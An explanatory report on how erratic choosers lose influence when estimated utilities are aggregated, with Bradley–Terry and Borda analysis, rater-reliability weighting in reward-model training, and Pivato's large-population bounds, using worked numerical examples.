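# Utility normalization as a remedy for the extra influence of consistent choosers

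## What is utility normalization, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Utility normalization means rescaling several people's utility functions to a common scale before adding them together. A utility function represents one person's preferences by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes more. Normalization began as a way to compare one person's utility with another's, an old problem in economics and philosophy. A more practical problem arises when researchers estimate people's utilities from their choices and add up the estimates, as they often do. People who choose erratically get smaller numbers than people who choose reliably, as if they cared less, so they have less influence on the total. Normalization might remove this disadvantage by making everyone's numbers the same size.

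### Why a utility function has no natural unit

Suppose Cy likes option B best, then C, then A. This ranking alone does not determine how far apart the options are. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 how to measure these distances using gambles. We assign A the number 0 and B the number 1, then find the gamble between them that Cy considers exactly as good as having C for certain. If that gamble is a 60 per cent chance of B and a 40 per cent chance of A, then C gets 0.6. Anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy four consistency axioms has a utility function of this kind.

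But the analyst, not Cy, chose the 0 and the 1. If the analyst had started with 20 for A and 70 for B, C would have come out at 50, and the new numbers would predict Cy's choices between gambles just as well. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees but describe the same temperatures. The ratios between differences stay the same when the scale changes, so C lies 60 per cent of the way from A to B on any scale that represents Cy's preferences.

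None of this matters when only one person is involved, but it causes a problem when we compare two people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions give no meaning to the claim that the difference in utility between Alice's drinks is twice the difference between Bob's. Yet people seem to make such comparisons all the time, and any moral theory that adds up satisfied preferences needs them.

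The zero point and unit of each person's utilities are both arbitrary, but when utilities are added, only the choice of unit can change the ranking of options. Adding 20 to each of Bob's utilities raises every option's total by 20, which leaves the ranking as it was. Multiplying them by ten makes his likes and dislikes count ten times as much in the sum, though nothing about Bob has changed. Anyone who adds utilities has therefore picked a unit for each person, knowingly or not, and those units determine each person's influence, meaning how far that person's preferences move the aggregate ranking.

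Despite this difficulty, there is a well-known argument for adding people's utilities, due to the economist John Harsanyi. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper about training language models on the choices of people who disagree, restates it. If each person's preferences over gambles fit a utility function, society's preferences do too and treat people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all individuals are, then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. *The Sign Estimator* takes this as a reason to aim for a reward model (a scoring function trained on human comparisons and used to steer an AI system) that adds up users' utilities. However, Harsanyi's argument doesn't establish how to put Alice's and Bob's utilities on a common scale.

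### What choices reveal

In practice, hardly anyone elicits utilities through carefully tuned gambles. Analysts usually show people pairs of options and record which one they pick. But people may answer the same question differently on different occasions, as Li and Xu (2026) note in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*. A utility function that must predict every choice with certainty cannot reproduce such answers, so the analyst needs a model of error as well as a model of preference.

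The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person picks option a over option b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives one half when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as a's utility rises above the other option's. The coefficient β measures how consistently the person picks the option they prefer. When β = 0, both options are equally likely whatever their utilities, and when β is very large, the person almost always picks the one they prefer. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call β the "rationality coefficient". According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a model with such a coefficient is the most common way to represent human feedback in reward learning, the branch of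 machine learning that estimates what people want from how they respond.

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from a simple model of choice. Each time a person compares two options, the appeal of each shifts up or down by a random amount, and the person picks whichever is more appealing at that moment. If the shifts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities exactly match the formula. β is then 1 divided by the scale of the shifts, so larger shifts mean a smaller β.

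Now turn the formula round. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(u(a) − u(b)).

An analyst with plenty of data can estimate the left-hand side precisely, but the right-hand side is a product, and the choices do not show how to split it. Someone who picks a over b 88 per cent of the time might have a utility gap of 2 and a consistency of 1. A gap of 1 with a consistency of 2, or a gap of 0.5 with a consistency of 4, would produce the same percentage. Li and Xu state the general result that multiplying the utilities and the scale of the noise by the same positive constant leaves the probability of every response unchanged. In several of their standard examples they set the noise scale to 1, which is harmless when there is one decision-maker. The choices do not determine the zero point of utility either. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a survey, notes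 that only differences in utility enter the probabilities, so adding a constant to every option's utility changes nothing.

The utility fitted to the data is therefore β times the person's utility. More data cannot separate the two factors, because they appear only as a product. Outside information can sometimes help. Ghosal and colleagues first gave people a known goal to pursue, estimated β from how well they pursued it, then used that estimate to interpret later feedback. This works if people are about as consistent in following an assigned goal as in following their own wishes, and it requires an extra round of data collection. Much of the earlier work they review leaves β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1, and other work gives it one fixed value.

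Using a shared β would be harmless if everyone really had the same β, because it would scale all the fitted utilities equally. It causes a problem when people differ, because the axioms don't specify a unit for each person's utility, and the fitting procedure sets that unit according to how consistently the person chooses.

### Ada, Ben and Cy

A constructed example shows how much this can matter. Ada, Ben and Cy must choose one of three options, A, B or C. Ada wants A and is indifferent between the other two. Ben and Cy both like B best, find C fairly good and put A last. Ada is a very consistent chooser, with β = 4, while Ben and Cy each have β = 1. In pairwise choices, Ada picks A over B about 98 times in 100. Ben picks B over A only about 73 times in 100, and B over C about 60 times. The example assumes there are enough choices to estimate each person's fitted utilities exactly, with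 the zero point at that person's worst option.

| Option | Ada's utility | Ada's fitted utility | Ben's and Cy's utility, each (fitted utility is the same) | Sum of fitted utilities | Sum after range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0 | **4** | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

When the fitted utilities are added up, A wins with 4, against 2 for B and 1.2 for C, even though two of the three people like A least. With the true utilities, B would beat A by 2 to 1. Ada's reliability multiplied her influence by four, which was enough to outvote the other two.

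The example assumes that Ada's true utilities make her care about getting A over B exactly as much as Ben cares about getting B over A, which no record of choices could establish. If Ada instead had utilities of 4, 0 and 0 and a β of only 1, she would choose in exactly the same way, and the total of 4 would be correct for her. The example shows what goes wrong if Ada differs from the others only in how noisily she chooses, but she may instead care more.

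It also simplifies the procedure. The analyst fits a separate utility function for each of Ada, Ben and Cy, and only then adds the functions together. Standard reward model training is cruder. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it fits a single function to everybody's comparisons, as though all the annotators shared one preference mechanism.

### Two ways to normalize

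Range normalization rescales each person's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1:

r(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u).

Variance normalization rescales them so that their variance across the options is 1. With the average moved to 0 for convenience, the formula is

z(x) = (u(x) − mean of u) / (standard deviation of u).

In both formulas, the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation are calculated over an option set, which is a list of options with any weights the analyst assigns to them.

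Either scheme might help Ben and Cy because β cancels when the fitted utility βu replaces u, since it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Under range normalization, Ada's 4, 0, 0 becomes 1, 0, 0, while Ben's and Cy's numbers stay the same because they already run from 0 to 1. The totals are then 1 for A, 2 for B and 1.2 for C, so B wins. These match the true totals only because the example gave everyone a true range of 1. Variance normalization also puts B first, with totals of 1.56 for B, −0.38 for C and −1.18 for A, again by a calculation made for this reference.

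Normalization cannot help a person with β = 0, who chooses at random. With unlimited data, their fitted utilities all come out equal, just like those of someone who is indifferent between the options, and both formulas would divide by zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave a completely flat utility function unchanged, reasoning that an indifferent person has no preference for the scaling to affect. That reasoning fails for the random chooser, who may have strong preferences that cannot be recovered from their choices.

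Range and variance normalization were both originally proposed as ways to choose a unit for utility functions that one already has. Economists also call range normalization the zero-one rule, and Amartya Sen was already disputing its claim to fairness in 1970. Adding utilities after range-normalizing them is called relative utilitarianism, which *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for collective choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalization because they think it most plausibly gives every person an "equal say". Applying the same formulas to estimated utilities, to remove differences in consistency, is a further step that needs its own defence.

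### Who loses weight, and why it may seem unfair

Liu and colleagues observe that annotators who supply comparisons for language models can differ in attention and consistency as well as in expertise and values. In other settings, children, people with cognitive impairments, and anyone who is tired or in a hurry might also choose erratically. The size of these differences is an empirical question. Consistency may also vary within one person. Ghosal and colleagues expect more noise where feedback is harder to give, and the same annotator may be dependable on one type of question and close to guessing on another. A person could therefore lose influence on the questions they find hard.

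Giving inconsistent people less weight is sometimes the right thing to do. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes CrowdBT, a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives inconsistent annotators less weight to get a better overall score. If annotators are all trying to judge the same thing, such as which of two essays is clearer, unreliable annotators measure it poorly, and the analyst wrongs nobody by trusting the better ones.

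Ben's case is different because his choices are evidence about what *he* wants, and nobody else's choices can replace them. A child who picks her favourite meal 73 times in 100 because her attention wanders may want that meal as badly as an adult who picks his 98 times in 100. If the sum counts her about a quarter as much as him, she loses influence for being distractible, which seems irrelevant to how much say she should have. The people most likely to lose influence this way may also be the least able to notice it or complain. This objection holds only to the extent that erratic choice is noise, since someone who wavers because the options matter little to them has no obvious claim to more weight.

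Two questions remain about normalization as a remedy. The first is whether it removes the effect of inconsistency when analysts must estimate utilities from a limited number of choices, rather than the unlimited number that Ada, Ben and Cy provided. The second is what drawbacks it has, given that it discards each person's scale without checking what produced it.

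## How does erratic choosing reduce a person's weight?

Erratic choosing reduces a person's weight under each of three ways of combining people's choices, but by very different amounts. The analyst can fit a separate function to each person's choices and add the results, as in the example of Ada, Ben and Cy. The analyst can instead fit one function to everybody's comparisons, which Liu and colleagues describe as standard for reward models. Some methods from crowdsourcing also fit one function, but estimate each rater's reliability at the same time.

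### Fitting each person separately

A fitted utility is β times the true utility. Writing uᵢ and βᵢ for person i's utility function and consistency, the total for option x is therefore

β₁u₁(x) + β₂u₂(x) + … + βₙuₙ(x),

and each person's influence is proportional to their β.

This influence has no upper limit. In the example, option A's score equals Ada's β, and option B's score equals the number of people like Ben. With β = 4, Ada outvotes three such people and ties with four. With β = 50, she would outvote 49.

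The differences in behaviour behind these weights can be tiny. Ada would pick B over A about once in 150 choices at β = 5 and about once in 22,000 at β = 10. Hardly any study would ask her enough questions to tell the two apart, yet she has twice as much influence at β = 10. If she never picks B, the logarithm of her odds of picking A is infinite, and no finite utilities fit her choices best. One remedy is to add a small penalty on large utilities, as *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) does for the pooled version of the problem. An analyst who adds this penalty when fitting each person separately also decides, perhaps without noticing, how much a perfectly consistent person counts.

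### Pooling everyone's choices

A pooled fit gives each option x a single score r(x). The analyst chooses the scores so that σ(r(a) − r(b)) is as close as possible, across all pairs, to q(a,b), the share of comparisons between a and b in which people picked a. When people disagree, usually no set of scores matches every share exactly, and it isn't obvious which scores will fit best.

A theorem settles this for an idealized case. The fitted scores rank options by their Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over the options it could face. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. They assume unlimited comparisons, a score for each option that can take any value, and pairs whose two members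 come independently from the same distribution. The fit then minimizes

L(r) = −E[q(a,b) ln σ(r(a) − r(b))],

where E is the average over pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to r(a) must be zero, which gives

E_b[σ(r(a) − r(b))] = E_b[q(a,b)],

with both averages taken over the rival option b. The right-hand side is the Borda score of a. The left-hand side is f(r(a)), where f(t) = E_b[σ(t − r(b))]. This function f is the same for every option and always increases with t, so an option has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

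Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work long predates reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for language model training, where the annotator's identity is "hidden context", meaning that it affects the choice but is not part of the reward model's input.

For erratic choosers, the useful fact is that q(a,b) is an average over people. If everyone answers equally often, an option's Borda score is the average of one personal score per person:

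average over b of σ(βᵢ(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b))).

Someone with β = 0 adds one half to every option's score, which doesn't affect the ranking. As β rises, the person's scores for different options move apart but stay between 0 and 1. In the limit, a perfectly consistent person adds to option a's score the share of its rivals that they rank below it.

If Ada, Ben and Cy each give the same number of answers on each pair, a calculation made for this reference gives the following scores.

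| Option | Ada (β = 4) | Ben and Cy, each (β = 1) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.982 | 0.312 | **0.535** |
| B | 0.259 | 0.665 | 0.530 |
| C | 0.259 | 0.523 | 0.435 |

A still wins narrowly. Ada's consistency decides the outcome, because B would win by 0.571 to 0.451 if she were as erratic as the other two. But being more consistent would now add little to her influence. Even if she never made an error, A would lead by only 0.541 to 0.527, and one more person like Ben would put B ahead.

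Halpern and colleagues point out that even a small lead in score can shift a lot of probability in the next stage of training, which moves a language model towards high-scoring responses. They also note that many prominent deployments replace the labels on each pair with the majority label before fitting. In the example, A gets 50.7 per cent of the labels against B and 56.4 per cent against C, so this step would give A all the labels in both pairs.

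Differences in consistency change a pooled ranking only when people have different true utilities. If Ada, Ben and Cy had the same true utilities, everyone with a positive β would put the options in the same order, and so would the average.

The limit on Ada also applies to people who care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly need to know about the grant, but the pooled fit gives it a low score because most comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no procedure can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. An analyst who has only the pooled data therefore cannot work out how much each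 person should have counted.

### The influence curve

The Borda theorem shows that consistency has a limited effect but doesn't give a simple formula for its size. Proposition 1 of *The Sign Estimator* gives one under stronger assumptions. Each option has a list of numerical features, and a person's fitted utility is a weighted sum of them, with the weights given by a vector θ. (The paper calls this vector β, which this report uses for consistency.) Let X be the difference in features between the two options in a comparison, so that the person picks the first with probability σ(X·θ). Assume that X follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with covariance matrix Σ.

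The vector θ̂ that best fits the pooled choices satisfies

E[σ(X·θ̂)X] = E[σ(X·θ)X],

where the average on the right runs over people as well as comparisons. For a normal X, a result known as Stein's lemma allows us to replace the average of σ(X·θ)X with Σθ times the average slope σ'(X·θ). Applying it to both sides and cancelling Σ leaves

θ̂ ∝ E[w(θ)θ], with w(θ) = E_X[σ'(X·θ)].

The pooled fit therefore recovers a weighted average of people's utility vectors, up to an overall scale. Since σ'(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), the weight w is largest, at one quarter, for someone who is equally likely to pick either option in every choice, and it falls as their choices become more predictable.

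*The Sign Estimator* concludes that pooling amplifies uncertain users and discounts confident ones. This appears to contradict the argument above because the paper uses a different baseline. It compares the pooled fit with a plain average of the vectors θ. Since θ already contains β, that average gives consistent people extra weight in proportion to β, and pooling reduces their influence relative to it. To see whether erratic people lose influence, we should compare people who care equally and differ only in β.

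Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and let s be the length of θ. For people who care equally, s is proportional to β. Each person then adds to the sum a vector that points in the direction of their own preferences and has length

s·w = s·E[σ'(sZ)],

where Z is a standard normal variable. The values below come from numerical integration carried out for this reference. The second column gives the share of comparisons in which the person picks the option they prefer.

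| Length s | Picks preferred option | Weight w | Contribution s·w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.236 | 0.118 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 78% | 0.151 | 0.303 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.091 | 0.365 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.049 | 0.389 |
| Limit | 100% | 0 | 0.399 |

Erratic people still count for less under pooling, and very erratic people lose almost as much as they would if the analyst fitted everyone separately. Lowering s from 1 to 0.25 divides a person's contribution by 3.4, compared with 4 under separate fitting. Extra consistency adds much less at the top of the scale, where raising s from 1 to 4 multiplies the contribution by only 1.8. Pooling therefore restrains very consistent people much more than it helps very erratic ones.

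The last row of the table conflicts with a claim in the paper. *The Sign Estimator* states that the product w(θ)θ tends to zero as θ grows, and infers that the users with the most predictable choices "are ignored". With normally distributed X, this is wrong. Only the weight w tends to zero. Substituting t = sZ gives

s·E[σ'(sZ)] = ∫ σ'(t) φ(t/s) dt,

where φ is the standard normal density. As s grows, φ(t/s) rises towards φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 for every t, and σ' integrates to 1. The contribution therefore increases steadily towards 0.399 and stays there. A very consistent person is uncertain only about near-ties, and the share of comparisons that are near-ties for them shrinks in proportion to 1/s, which the factor s exactly offsets.

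The paper's own two-option example supports the same conclusion. A fraction α of users mildly favour option 1, with a utility of 1 against 0 for the alternative, and everyone else gives it a utility of −M. If α is 0.7, the pooled fit ranks option 1 higher however large M is. But as M grows without limit, the mild group needs at least 68 per cent of the population to win. If the others had no influence on the fit, a mild group of any size would win. Their influence is capped, which they could fairly object to if M is large because they care a lot, but the cap is desirable if M is large only because they choose carefully.

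That ceiling applies to the whole vector θ, so a person can lose influence on one issue because they have a strong preference on another. In another of the paper's examples, half the users have θ = (2, −1) and half have θ = (0, 1). Their preferences on the second feature cancel, so the plain average is (1, 0). The pooled fit, calculated for this reference, points in the direction (0.282, 0.065), which leans toward the second group's view on the second feature. The first group also cares about the first feature, which makes its choices more predictable and lowers its w on both features.

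### Estimating each rater's reliability

The remaining procedure keeps a single set of scores but gives every rater a consistency parameter:

P(rater i picks a over b) = σ(βᵢ(r(a) − r(b))).

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, estimate the scores and the parameters together, improving each in turn. They are motivated by the view that data from people with different levels of familiarity with the items should not have equal influence on the result, which is the reverse of the worry about erratic choosers.

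To see how much influence it has, let d = r(a) − r(b) and let y be 1 if the rater picks a and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to d is

βᵢ(y − σ(βᵢd)).

Each answer thus pulls on the scores in proportion to the rater's β. The variance of this pull is the Fisher information, which measures how much one answer narrows down d:

βᵢ²σ'(βᵢd).

When two options are close in utility, one answer from rater i carries information of about βᵢ²/4 on the gap d between them, where βᵢ measures the rater's consistency. One answer from a rater with β = 4 is then worth 16 answers from a rater with β = 1. This advantage shrinks as the gap widens, because the consistent rater's answer becomes almost certain in advance. That answer is worth only 1.4 of the other rater's answers at d = 1, and less than one at d = 2.

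Weighting each rater by β² makes sense when all raters are measuring the same thing. Statisticians combine independent measurements by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. A rater's noise has scale 1/β, so the inverse of its variance is proportional to β².

The same weights have a very different effect when people want opposite things. Suppose one person with β = 4 prefers a to b, and her opponents, each with β = 1, prefer b to a by the same true utility gap. The table shows how many opponents it takes to offset her preference. This calculation, made for this reference, assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of answers from each person, and consistency parameters that the analyst already knows.

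| Procedure | Opponents needed, true gap 1 | Opponents needed, true gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fits, then adding | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One pooled fit | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Shared scores with known β | 8.3 | 15.8 |

Modelling consistency explicitly gives the consistent person the most weight of all. It corrects for noise in the estimate of a score that everyone is assumed to share, by relying on the people who measure it best.

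The 2013 CrowdBT model instead defines reliability as the probability η that a rater gives the answer a Bradley–Terry chooser would give, rather than the opposite answer. An ordinary rater has η = 1, a random one has η = 0.5, and one who always reverses has η = 0. When two options are nearly tied, the information in an answer is (2η − 1)²/4, so a rater's weight again falls with the square of 2η − 1 as their answers become more random.

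One person's choices reveal only the product of their consistency, β, and the utility gap between the options, so they can't be used to determine β separately. If two raters have the same utility gaps, however, dividing one product by the other gives the ratio of their consistencies. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) uses this to estimate such ratios from choices alone, without separate calibration. This interpretation of the ratio depends on the paper's assumption that the raters share their utilities.

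On questions of fact, the approach has some support. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* proves that when raters differ in reliability, modelling the difference gives more precise scores than assuming they are all alike, at least in large samples. The gain in its experiments was modest. One partly simulated test, based on comparisons of 490 texts by reading difficulty, scored each method's ranking on how well it matched the known reading levels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best methods that modelled reliability scored 0.375, CrowdBT scored 0.354 and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 0.340.

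Noise in people's choices can also be useful, even when there is a right answer. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong study experts who each receive a private clue about an unknown fact and then vote. Groups of somewhat erratic experts can outperform groups of perfectly rational ones, because the randomness in their votes carries weak information about their clues that deterministic votes would hide. Below a certain level of rationality, simple majority voting is the most robust way to combine the votes.

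### When dissent looks like noise

So far we have assumed that the consistency parameters are known. In practice, rater-reliability models estimate them from the same choices as the scores, which creates a further problem when people have different values. A rater gets a high β if their answers fit the shared scores, so someone who answers with perfect consistency according to different values can get a low β, just like someone who answers at random.

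Erratic choosing can remove a person's influence entirely, as it does for Ben and Cy in the example with Ada. The model fits one shared set of scores to all three people's choices by maximum likelihood and gives each person a consistency parameter, β, of zero or more. According to a calculation made for this reference, which assumes unlimited data spread evenly over people and pairs, the best fit adopts Ada's preferences, with A first and B and C tied. Ben and Cy each get a β of zero, so the model treats them as choosing at random even though they agree with each other completely. The likelihood is higher when the scores fit Ada because her near-certain choices would be extremely improbable under scores that suited Ben and Cy, while their milder choices are only somewhat improbable under pure chance.

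Some models also allow negative parameters. Jin and colleagues use them for adversarial raters, meaning people who try to make the final ranking the opposite of the true one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build a training method around the same idea. Their system learns one reward function together with a "trust" value α for each expert, in the place where β stood above. To reduce its prediction errors, the training procedure adjusts each expert's trust in the direction of

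(y − σ(αΔR))ΔR,

where ΔR is the difference in learned reward between the two options compared. Answers that agree with the current reward function push trust up. Answers unrelated to it pull trust towards zero, on average, and answers that consistently oppose it push trust below zero. The system then counts each of that expert's answers as evidence for the option they rejected.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the assumption that reliable experts outnumber adversarial ones. An expert's apparent quality depends on the reward function learned so far, and reversing both that function and every trust value leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine which version is right. When the assumption held in their synthetic experiments, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time. It also did better than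 existing methods on four simulated control tasks. But the experimenters set the true reward for each of those tasks, so an expert who opposed it was wrong.

There is no true reward against which to check our three choosers' choices. If their parameters can be negative, two fits explain the choices equally well. In one, A is the best option and Ben and Cy systematically report the opposite of the truth. In the other, A is the worst option and Ada does. The rule that most people are reliable selects the second fit, so every choice Ada makes in favour of A counts against A, and counts heavily because she chooses so consistently. A minority whose values oppose the majority's would produce the same data as a group of saboteurs, so it would be treated the same way.

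An estimate of reliability based on agreement with shared scores doesn't distinguish consistent dissenters from random choosers. Asking people the same question twice would help to tell them apart, since only the dissenters reliably repeat their answers.

The distinction matters for language models because similar methods are now used to train them. Hosseini and colleagues describe RE-PO, which estimates each annotator's reliability along with the chance that each label is correct, and RGPO, which scales training updates according to agreement with an estimated consensus. Such weighting suits checks for factual errors, but it is much harder to defend when annotators judge how blunt an answer should be or how it should handle a contested political question. Halpern and colleagues make the broader criticism that standard methods treat conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a single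 truth. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate* covers only tasks such as rating the difficulty of delivery routes, where it attributes disagreement to differences in expertise. It leaves polarized experts, who may need more than one consensus ranking, to future work.

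## Whose choices are noisier, and when does that change the result?

Unequal weights can change a ranking when consistent choosers tend to want different things from erratic ones. If both groups want the same mix of things, each option's supporters lose weight in the same proportion, so the same option wins.

### The covariance condition

Suppose the analyst fits each person separately and averages the results. Since the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, the average fitted utility of option x is

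E[βu(x)] = E[β]E[u(x)] + Cov(β, u(x)),

where E is the average over people. E[β] is the same positive number for every option, so the first term ranks options exactly as their true average utilities do. Only the covariance can change the ranking. It is positive if people who are more consistent than average also tend to like x more than average.

Each person's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between options matter. Let g = u(b) − u(a) be a person's preference for b over a. Dividing by E[β] gives

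E[βg] / E[β] = E[g] + r × (SD(β) / E[β]) × SD(g),

where r is the correlation between β and g. The fitted utilities put the wrong option first if the last term has the opposite sign to b's true lead, E[g], and is larger.

For example, suppose 60 per cent of people prefer B to A by one unit of utility, and 40 per cent prefer A to B by the same amount. Half the population has β = 1, and the other half, who choose more consistently, has β = 3. In the first case below, the share of people with β = 3 is the same among A's supporters as among B's. In the second, 30 per cent of B's supporters and 80 per cent of A's have β = 3. All the worked examples in this section were calculated for this report.

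| | Consistency unrelated to preference | Consistency related to preference |
|---|---|---|
| Average β of B's supporters | 2 | 1.6 |
| Average β of A's supporters | 2 | 2.6 |
| True lead of B, E[g] | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| E[β]E[g] | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cov(β, g) | 0 | −0.48 |
| Lead of B in fitted utilities | **0.4** | **−0.08** |

People want the same things in both cases, and β has the same overall distribution, but A wins in the second. A correlation of −0.41 would have produced a tie. If B's support had been 52 per cent, a correlation of −0.08 would have done so, so close contests are much easier to overturn.

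The same formula applies to any procedure that adds up weighted utilities, with the weight in place of β. Pooled fitting limits the weight of very consistent people, so the weights vary less and the possible error is smaller.

### What a large population can fix

Even if consistency and preference are unrelated, the most consistent members of a small group may happen to agree. Suppose three people prefer B and two prefer A, and each is equally likely to have β = 1 or β = 3. A wins 19 per cent of the time. If 15 people prefer B and 10 prefer A, A wins 2 per cent of the time, and if the split is 60 to 40, A wins less than once in 10,000 times.

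Pivato (2013) proves a general result of this kind in *Statistical utilitarianism*. Each voter i has a utility function uᵢ and a calibration constant cᵢ, which converts uᵢ to a common scale. A social planner wants the option x with the highest average of cᵢuᵢ(x). She doesn't know the constants, and she sees each utility function only with an error, as vᵢ = uᵢ + εᵢ. So she ignores the constants and picks the option with the highest average of vᵢ(x).

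Pivato assumes that the constants are independent random variables, each with an expected value of 1 and a variance of at most σ_c². The errors average zero, are independent between voters and of the constants, and have a variance of at most σ_ε². For each option, the average squared utility is below M². The theorem states that the planner's choice is within δ of the best possible average, with probability at least 1 − p, if the number of voters is at least

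8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (pδ²).

To prove it, Pivato notes that the planner's error in valuing an option is the average of (cᵢ − 1)uᵢ(x) − εᵢ(x). Every term has an expected value of zero, and the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to the number of voters. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses a quantity's variance to bound the probability that it is far from its mean, then shows that errors larger than δ/2 are unlikely when there are many voters. If the planner's errors for the best option and the one she picks are both smaller than δ/2, her pick is at most δ worse than the best. In Pivato's example, 600,000 voters are enough to give a 99 per cent probability that her pick falls short of the optimum by no more than 1.1 per cent of the utility range.

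The proof has a gap when there are more than two options. It treats the planner's choice and the true optimum as fixed in advance, but the planner's choice depends on the random errors and the optimum depends on the random constants. Replacing the 8 in the formula with 4N, where N is the number of options, repairs the proof. This makes no difference for two options, but for ten it raises the figure in the example to three million voters.

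To apply the argument to consistency, we have to reverse it. Pivato's constants convert observed utilities into true ones, whereas β converts true utilities into fitted ones. Setting c = 1/β would violate the assumptions, because fitted utilities tend to be large where β is large, and so where c is small. But the same proof works if we hold the true utilities fixed and let β vary independently of them. The bound it gives is very cautious. For the 60–40 contest, it requires about 1,000 people to make the right result 95 per cent certain, although an exact calculation shows that 25 are enough.

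Pivato also applies the theorem to relative utilitarianism, where cᵢ is the true range of utility that normalization discards. If these ranges vary independently, as the theorem requires, his bound becomes 8σ_c²/(pδ²) voters. The 8 again has to be replaced by 4N, because the true optimum still depends on the unknown constants. So in a large population where neither consistency nor strength of preference is related to what people want, adding the raw fitted utilities and adding the normalized ones should both come close to the right answer, and normalization would do little to improve the result.

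The assumption most likely to fail is that every constant has an expected value of 1. Pivato says this loses no generality, since we can rescale any voter's utility function to make it true. But the planner can rescale only if she knows each voter's expected constant. If A's supporters are more consistent and she doesn't know it, the error doesn't average out, and a larger population makes the wrong result more certain.

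Errors that people share cause a similar problem. Pivato cites evidence that people systematically misjudge their own happiness, but the theorem covers only errors that average zero. It also requires β to have finite variance, which it may lack if some people never make a mistake. Pivato calls these statistical regularities "the key assumption" and leaves it to empirical research to determine whether real populations have them.

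### Who chooses consistently

The best-known evidence comes from the Netherlands, where Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave 1,182 adults from a representative online panel 25 budgeting problems each. In each problem, the participant divided points between two accounts, at an exchange rate that varied between problems. The computer then chose one account at random, and the participant kept only the points in it. Participants received euros for the points they kept in one randomly chosen problem.

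The researchers checked whether any utility function could have produced each person's choices. No function could have if, for example, the person chose X when they could have afforded Y, then chose Y when X would have cost less. The consistency score measures how far all of a person's budgets would have to shrink before such contradictions disappeared, and a score of 1 means there were none. The average score was 0.881, which corresponds to shrinking the budgets by about 12 per cent.

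Low-income participants scored 3.3 percentage points below high-income ones, and less educated participants 2.6 points below more educated ones. Women scored 2.4 points below men, and older people 5.1 points below younger people. Even the age gap, the largest, is only about 0.4 of a standard deviation, judging by the paper's wealth regression, so the groups overlap heavily. Households also had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth if the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher for consistency, controlling for income, education, occupation and household structure. Choi and colleagues report the same range in the 2014 *American Economic Review* version.

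Rich and poor people often want different things from governments, as do young and old people. If older, poorer and less educated people were also more erratic in other kinds of choice, adding up fitted utilities would favour the young, the educated and the well-off wherever the groups' preferences differed.

However, Choi and colleagues also measured one preference directly, willingness to take risks, and its correlation with consistency was only 0.113. Suppose β were correlated that weakly with people's choice between two options, its standard deviation were half its mean, and everyone cared equally about the choice. Differences in β could then overturn majorities of up to about 53 per cent. Group differences in consistency therefore aren't enough to predict how much a particular ranking will shift, because that depends on whether the groups disagree about the options.

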